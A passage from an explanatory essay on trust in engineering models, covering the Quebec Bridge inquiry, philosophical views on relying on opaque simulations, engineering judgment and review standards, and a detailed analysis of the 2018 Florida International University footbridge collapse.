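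Structures that don't meet the conditions of the safe theorem fail this way. A ductile member at its limit would have kept carrying its share of the load while it stretched, and the bending might have given the crew days of warning at a constant load. A buckling chord carries less and less as it bends, so the bridge had no stable state to reach. The visible bends were a sign that the chords were close to buckling, but the engineers judged them tolerable, much as engineers in Florida misjudged the cracks in a footbridge in 2018.

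The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found that the steel and workmanship were good and the weather was normal. It blamed the collapse on the defective design of the chords, which it attributed to errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper, not to negligence, a wish to save money or a lack of common professional knowledge. The commissioners also called the low assumed weight a "grave error" that would have been enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound. They thought nothing could have saved the structure after 27 August, though better judgement by those in charge might have saved the men.

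They also found that nobody had made the special tests that a design of this size required, and that engineers did not yet understand steel columns well enough to design such a bridge economically. Engineers could build one that was unquestionably safe, but only with considerably more metal than they might have needed with better knowledge. Cooper and Szlapka instead used higher stresses than past practice had established, on a record span with columns larger than anyone had tested.

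## Trusting the people who build, check and read the model

The sixth premise is that the people who use a model's result read it and apply it correctly. The engineers at Quebec could see the bridge's chords bending, and they had to decide what the bends meant. One engineer can work through the footbridge formula by hand, understand every term and take responsibility for the result. A computer model of a large bridge involves many more people. Programmers she has never met wrote the software, one colleague builds the mesh, another copies numbers from the output into the design, and a reviewer at a different firm signs a certificate. Each of them relies on work that they haven't checked and often couldn't check.

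### Programs that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process **epistemically opaque** to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that matters for judging its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even bookbinding is opaque to some of us by that definition, though anyone who cares enough can learn it. Humphreys thinks simulations are opaque in a stronger sense, which he calls essential opacity, because no human could ever know all the relevant steps.

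Even with more effort, programmers can't test every path through a program with many branches. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰ possible paths, or about a billion. A computer that tested a thousand paths a second would need 12 days to try them all. With 60 branches, it would need 36 million years. John Symons and Jack Horner put the number of paths in a typical scientific program at more than 100 million. They argue that testing a sample doesn't establish how many errors the other paths contain, because software errors may not follow the patterns assumed in ordinary error statistics.

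Engineers use such programs every day, mostly with good results. Philosophers disagree about what entitles them to.

One view is that people are entitled to trust a simulation by default, as they trust their eyes or a stranger's directions, unless they have a reason to doubt it. Claus Beisbart has defended a version of this view, as have Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms. They draw on Tyler Burge, who argued that people could know very little if they had to justify every such source before relying on it. Barberousse and Vorms add that a simulation gets its credibility from the experts who built it and the mathematics it uses.

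Symons and Ramón Alvarado reject this. They point out that we don't trust someone to do mathematics well just because we trust mathematics. We want evidence that this person is good at it, and a program needs the same kind of evidence. Large simulations are also often new, or combine parts in new ways, so it may be sensible to start by assuming they contain mistakes. But it is hard to know where to stop demanding evidence. An engineer who checks her program against a load test relies on the surveyor's level, the surveyor, and the software that processed his readings. She has to take something on trust to begin at all. That justifies trust in general, but it gives her no reason to trust a program that nobody has tried on a bridge like hers.

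Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think a program's user doesn't need to see inside it. Under their **computational reliabilism**, she is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She can recognise such a process from outside by its "reliability indicators", which include how people tested it and how competent those people are. This is close to how engineers talk about a well-established program. Durán and Formanek also require the sources that vouch for the program to be reliable, but they leave open where the chain of sources vouching for other sources ends. Alvarado objects that anyone who relies on a machine needs to know how it fails as well as how often it succeeds, and that the causes of failure are usually inside the machine.

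Another difficulty is deciding which process has the good record. When Sleipner A sank in 1991, engineers had used NASTRAN successfully on a great many structures, but there was hardly any record of its use with skewed elements in a tricell wall. For a bridge unlike any other, there may be no record at all.

Alvarado proposes treating simulations as scientific instruments. People came to trust early instruments because makers refined and calibrated them and users learned what could go wrong, not because the theory behind them was sound. On this view, people should likewise trust a simulation because of how it has performed. The *Encyclopedia* notes that the proposal is too recent for objections to have developed fully, but one is clear. Unlike a thermometer, which touches what it measures, a simulation of an unbuilt bridge has no contact with the bridge. Its makers can calibrate it only on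 other structures, and someone then has to argue that the new one is similar enough. Even so, this seems the most useful of the views for an engineer, because it gives her a practical next step, testing the program on cases where she knows the answer.

Some philosophers prefer to trust the modellers' skill rather than the model. Symons and Alvarado reply that this fails to distinguish a scientist who relies on a simulation from a believer who relies on an oracle, because the oracle's interpreters may also be very skilled. Anyone who bases trust on skill therefore has to say what that skill consists of.

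### Engineering judgment

Engineers use the word "judgment" for the ability to decide what a calculation is good for when no rule settles the matter. They rely on it to decide which details to leave out, whether an answer is plausible, and when to stop believing a program. A designer who has worked on many footbridges expects a 20-metre span to sag by a few centimetres. If the calculated sag is half a metre, she looks for a misplaced decimal point before she orders a deeper girder.

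Julie Gainsburg, an education researcher, watched structural engineers at work and later studied how people learn the job. Gainsburg (2013), in *Learning to Model in Engineering*, describes modelling as a cycle of simplifying a real phenomenon, turning it into mathematics, solving the mathematics, interpreting the answer, and testing that interpretation against reality. School exercises often involve fitting a curve to data, but the engineers she observed rarely did this, mainly because their buildings didn't exist yet and they had no data to fit. Their hardest work was understanding a structure well enough to know how to simplify it. They regularly had to adapt standard methods, and a few tasks had no known procedure. Their goal was often a defensible method of analysis, since the numbers would change many times before the design was finished.

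According to Gainsburg, expert structural engineers recognise that nearly everything they work with is a model, including drawings, formulas and the contents of software. They know that each model rests on simplifications and that they have to predict how those simplifications will affect the design.

Few people teach engineering judgment directly. For her later study, Gainsburg chose 20 participants, from first-year students to veteran engineers, most of them connected to one Californian university. The veterans didn't share a definition of a mathematical model, the university had no deliberate plan for teaching modelling, and few students realised that they would need to learn it. New engineers start on small, standard parts of projects and move over several years to larger and less typical ones. Their judgment therefore comes from practice on structures that other people already understand,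 and it is probably least dependable on an unusual one. Even a veteran may have no more experience of a new type of bridge than a beginner has.

### Second opinions

Since any one person's judgment can fail, engineers have other people check the work. The easiest check is a hand calculation, which for Sleipner A would have shown that half the force of the water was missing from the computer analysis. A hand calculation is crude, but its errors are different from the computer's because it doesn't depend on a mesh, and everyone in the room can follow it.

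A second computer model gives a more detailed check, and it is most useful when a different person builds it from the drawings with different software. Someone who starts from the first analyst's input file will reproduce the mistakes in it. If two independent checks each catch nine out of ten serious errors, only one error in a hundred gets past both. But if both checkers leave out the joints, they will miss every error there, however careful they are with the rest.

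A peer reviewer can question a model's assumptions as well as its arithmetic. The value of the review depends on what the reviewer has agreed to look at, who pays her, and how much time she has.

Some organisations also grade the evidence for a model. NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The first edition, from 2008, scores a model from 0 to 4 on eight factors. Several concern the calculation, including verification, validation, the source of the inputs and the uncertainty of the results. Others concern the qualifications of the people involved, how well they manage the model, and how it has been used before. Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model scores six elements from 0 to 3: the accuracy of the geometry, the accuracy of the physics and materials, code verification, solution verification, validation,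 and the treatment of uncertainty. At level 0, the analysts rely on their own judgment and have assessed little or nothing. At level 3, they have made a formal assessment, and outside reviewers have examined nearly all of it.

These levels measure how much evidence people have collected and how carefully, not how accurate the model is. A crude model with thorough evidence can outscore a better one that nobody has tested. Averaging the scores would also be a mistake, because a model with five 3s and a 0 for validation averages 2.5, which looks respectable and hides the 0. Such a scale is useful mainly because it makes someone write that 0 down. A model can also score well on everything while its users put a different number into the design, which is roughly what happened in Miami.

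### The Florida footbridge

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto the eight-lane road beneath it. One construction worker and five people in cars died, and ten others were injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), attributes the collapse to errors in the design calculations, which a reviewer failed to catch.

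The main span was 174 feet (53 metres) long and weighed 950 tons. It was a truss, a frame of triangles, with the walkway as its bottom edge and a concrete canopy as its top. Unlike most trusses, which are steel and have a row of triangles along each side, it was concrete and had a single row down the middle, so if one member failed the load had no other route. The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, gave every diagonal a different angle so that the diagonals would line up with steel pipes from a tall mast and make the bridge look as if it hung from cables. The investigators found no other bridge like it.

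The part that failed was at the north end, where the last diagonal, number 11, met the deck beside an upright, number 12. The diagonal leaned at about 32 degrees to the deck, so it pushed both down and outwards. The outward push tended to slide its foot off the end of the deck. Builders had cast the diagonal on concrete that had already hardened, and friction and the steel bars crossing the joint between the two had to resist the sliding. The downward push helped by pressing the surfaces together.

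American engineers measure these forces in kips, thousands of pounds. FIGG used the highway code's formula for the strength of such a joint, which in this case comes to

capacity = 0.9 × (60 × area of steel in square inches + clamping force).

With 4.8 square inches of steel and a clamping force of 1,233 kips, the joint's capacity is 1,369 kips. The designers estimated the outward push, or shear, at 978 kips, so the joint seemed to have plenty of spare capacity.

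### Two models for one joint

FIGG had four computer models of the bridge. Two were two-dimensional models in a program called LARSA, one of the finished bridge and one of the main span during its move to the site. The other two were three-dimensional models of the main span in another program, LUSAS. One had the span simply resting on its piers, and the other fixed it at one pier to represent the finished bridge. A joint carries different forces at each stage of construction, so designers have to find the worst stage for each joint. FIGG took the shear forces for its joints almost entirely from the LUSAS models.

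After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each built a model of the span as it stood that day, using four different software packages. The results for the two ends of diagonal 11, in kips, were:

| | Shear at the foot | Shear at the top |
|---|---|---|
| FIGG's design | 978 | 133 |
| FIGG's LARSA model of the finished bridge | 1,990 | 2,077 |
| The highway agency's four models | 1,806 to 1,846 | 1,254 to 1,504 |

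The shear at the foot was therefore nearly double the design figure. The investigators couldn't identify the source of the low LUSAS numbers, because FIGG's calculations didn't contain enough detail. They also didn't check the accuracy of the LARSA model. They criticized FIGG for not using a much higher figure that it had available, and one of them told a public meeting that this was "for reasons unexplained".

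ENR (2019) found that a FIGG engineer had told investigators that he and his colleagues relied on LUSAS because they thought it would represent the area around the joint better. That model included all the steel rods and tendons. Their assumption was natural, but it confused fidelity with adequacy for purpose. The more detailed model was less accurate for the one number that mattered. When two of a firm's own models disagree by a factor of 15, as they did at the top of the diagonal, at least one of them is wrong or is calculating something different, and adding detail doesn't show which.

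FIGG had some excuse for discounting the LARSA figure. In the finished bridge, the mast and the second span would have taken much of the push, so the joint wouldn't have resisted 1,990 kips alone. But neither the second span nor the upper part of the mast had been built when the main span went up over the road.

The excuse also doesn't explain the clamping force, which FIGG took from the LARSA model it had rejected for the shear. Both come from the same diagonal. In LARSA the diagonal carried 2,341 kips along its length, at an angle of 31.79 degrees, so

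- the downward part was 2,341 × sin 31.79° = 1,233 kips;
- the outward part was 2,341 × cos 31.79° = 1,990 kips.

FIGG used the first number, which made the joint stronger, and replaced the second with 978. By the same geometry, a diagonal that pushes outwards with only 978 kips presses down with about 606 kips, and the joint's capacity falls to 805 kips. On this simple reckoning, the joint fails with either model's pair of numbers and passes only if the strength comes from one model and the load from the other.

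FIGG's figure for the clamping force was also too high because it was based on an exaggerated weight. Codes tell designers to overestimate loads, so FIGG had multiplied the bridge's weight by 1.25 and added the weight of a crowd. That is cautious when weight only does harm, but here the weight also held the joint together, so exaggerating it made the joint look stronger. Using only the permanent weight, without the 1.25 multiplier, the highway agency calculated a clamping force of 967 kips and a capacity of 1,130 kips. The load was about 1.6 times that capacity. The joint needed about 18 square inches of steel across it and had 4.8. Even these figures overstated the joint's strength, because the first crack passed above two of the eight main bars and several hollow pipes ran through the concrete nearby.

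FIGG calculated an outward push of 713 kips, before safety factors and leaving out a small allowance for temperature. A hand calculation would have shown that this was too low. Each end of the span supported half its weight, or 950 kips. If all of that weight passed through the last diagonal, the outward push would be 950/tan 31.79°, or about 1,530 kips, before any safety factors. Even if a quarter of the 950 kips went straight into the pier, the push would be about 1,150 kips.

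### A review without the joints

Florida required an independent firm to check a bridge this unusual, using different programs and methods from the designer's. FIGG, the designer, had planned to use another of its own offices, but the state objected, so FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger, an engineering firm, offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks. After two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

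Its engineer built his own computer model, as the rules required, but he calculated only the forces in the members of the finished bridge, without analysing the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it were never agreed. The firm still certified that it had verified the plans. It wasn't qualified for this type of work, because the state had found its application insufficient in 2013, but the state's website listed it as qualified by mistake.

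The bridge had an independent review, a second model and a signed certificate, but none of them covered the joint that broke. The state's manual required a "comprehensive, thorough" verification but didn't specifically require a check of every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a rule might have prevented the collapse. In June 2016 the state's engineers had identified the danger and told FIGG to pay particular attention to shear between the members at every stage of construction. They had sent their written comments for information only, and FIGG replied that it would check the stresses at each step in the final design.

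### Nineteen days of cracks

Designers seldom get to carry out the last step of Gainsburg's cycle, which is to test the interpretation against reality. In Miami the test began on 24 February, when workers removed the supports from under the new span beside the road and it carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud cracking sound and found a crack where diagonal 11 met the deck. The inspection firm reported the crack four days later and asked that it get special attention. FIGG replied on 7 March that the contractor should seal it.

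On 10 March transporters carried the span to its piers. Crews then released the tension in two steel rods that had squeezed diagonal 11 during the move, and the cracks became much worse. On 12 March the contractor sent FIGG photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were "rather large and/or of concern". Engineers often accept cracks in reinforced concrete up to about 0.4 mm wide. The cracks at this joint grew to more than 40 times that width, or at least 16 mm, and some were three or four inches deep.

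On 13 March FIGG told the contractor that it didn't see a safety issue, left a similar message for the state, and wrote to the contractor later that day to say it had confirmed this. It recommended tightening the two rods again. When the firm that was to do the tightening asked whether the engineer should analyse the bridge first, the contractor passed on FIGG's assurance. On the morning of 15 March FIGG's lead engineer went to see the cracks. According to the inspection firm's minutes, he remarked that they looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's own minutes omit this remark. At nine o'clock he told a meeting of everyone involved that there was no safety concern. The crew had just finished tightening the rods when the bridge fell onto the open road at about 1:46 p.m.

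The cracks had grown when the rods were loosened, so the plan was to return the bridge to its earlier condition by tightening them. A springy beam would recover this way, but cracked concrete and stretched steel don't, and the diagonal's foot had already moved outwards. Because the rods ran along the diagonal, tightening them would also add more outward push than clamping. Two rods pulling 280 kips each would add about 295 kips of clamping and 476 kips of outward push. The real effect was probably smaller, because investigators think one rod ended in the part of the joint that was already moving.

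FIGG's engineers had a calculation that made the joint safe and a joint that was visibly coming apart, and they went on believing the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that she has badly under-designed a joint. Cracks like these would appear in half of all badly under-designed joints but in only one sound joint in 10,000. Once she sees them, the probability that the joint is under-designed is

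(0.001 × 0.5)/(0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) = 0.83.

She can be very confident in her design beforehand and still ought to close the road.

The other organisations had also seen the cracks. Bruce Landsberg, the safety board's vice chairman, wrote that each of them seemed to have reasoned that if the engineer in charge said it was OK, it must be. They had ordinary grounds for relying on him, since he was experienced and the design was his. But even philosophers who defend trusting people by default say that this trust should last only until there is a reason for doubt. The cracks were such a reason, and by 12 March the contractor was emailing photographs of them.

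### What the designers said in their defence

FIGG disputes that its design caused the collapse. It blames the contractor for leaving the hardened concrete under diagonal 11 smooth instead of roughening it to improve the grip. Construction Dive, a trade news site, reported that FIGG hired the engineering firm Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, which tested full-size copies of the joint with rough and smooth surfaces. FIGG says the tests showed that the smooth surface was the fundamental cause of the collapse.

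The investigators agreed that the surface was smooth. They found that FIGG's plans called for roughening at some other joints but not at this one, although the state's general specifications required builders to roughen hardened concrete. They also concluded that even a roughened joint would have been too weak for the design load and could have failed. The 1,130-kip figure already includes the friction of a roughened surface.

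These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Code formulas are conservative and the design load includes safety factors, so a rough joint might have held up the bridge that day while still falling far short of what the code required. A full-scale test is good evidence about whether a rough joint would have held. It doesn't justify the missing steel, because the safety margin was meant to cover mistakes such as leaving the joint surface smooth.

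FIGG also argued that the contractor had strained the span by moving it. The span twice twisted slightly more than the permitted half a degree, but its overall shape was almost the same after the move as before, and the first crack at the joint had appeared two weeks earlier. The complaint that the reviewer should have analysed the joints is fair, but FIGG's own numbers were still wrong.

The Miami Herald reported that engineers from three federal agencies all traced the distress mainly to FIGG's errors, but their opinions were not fully independent. The highway agency did much of the safety board's technical work, and the board expelled the third agency, the workplace safety regulator OSHA, from the investigation for publishing a report that contained large portions of the board's own draft. The agreement among the highway agency's four models is better evidence, because each engineer used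 different software. Their figures for the shear at the foot of the diagonal, where the bridge failed, were within about 2% of one another. At the top they differed by up to 20%, but even the lowest was more than nine times FIGG's.

On 15 March, the engineers could have closed the road and propped up the span while they argued about the cause, though this would have caused some traffic jams. The NTSB recommended that Florida add a rule to its agreements with local bodies. When structural cracks first appear during construction, those responsible would have to immediately close the bridge and the road beneath it and support the bridge's full weight, whatever the designer thinks of the cracks.
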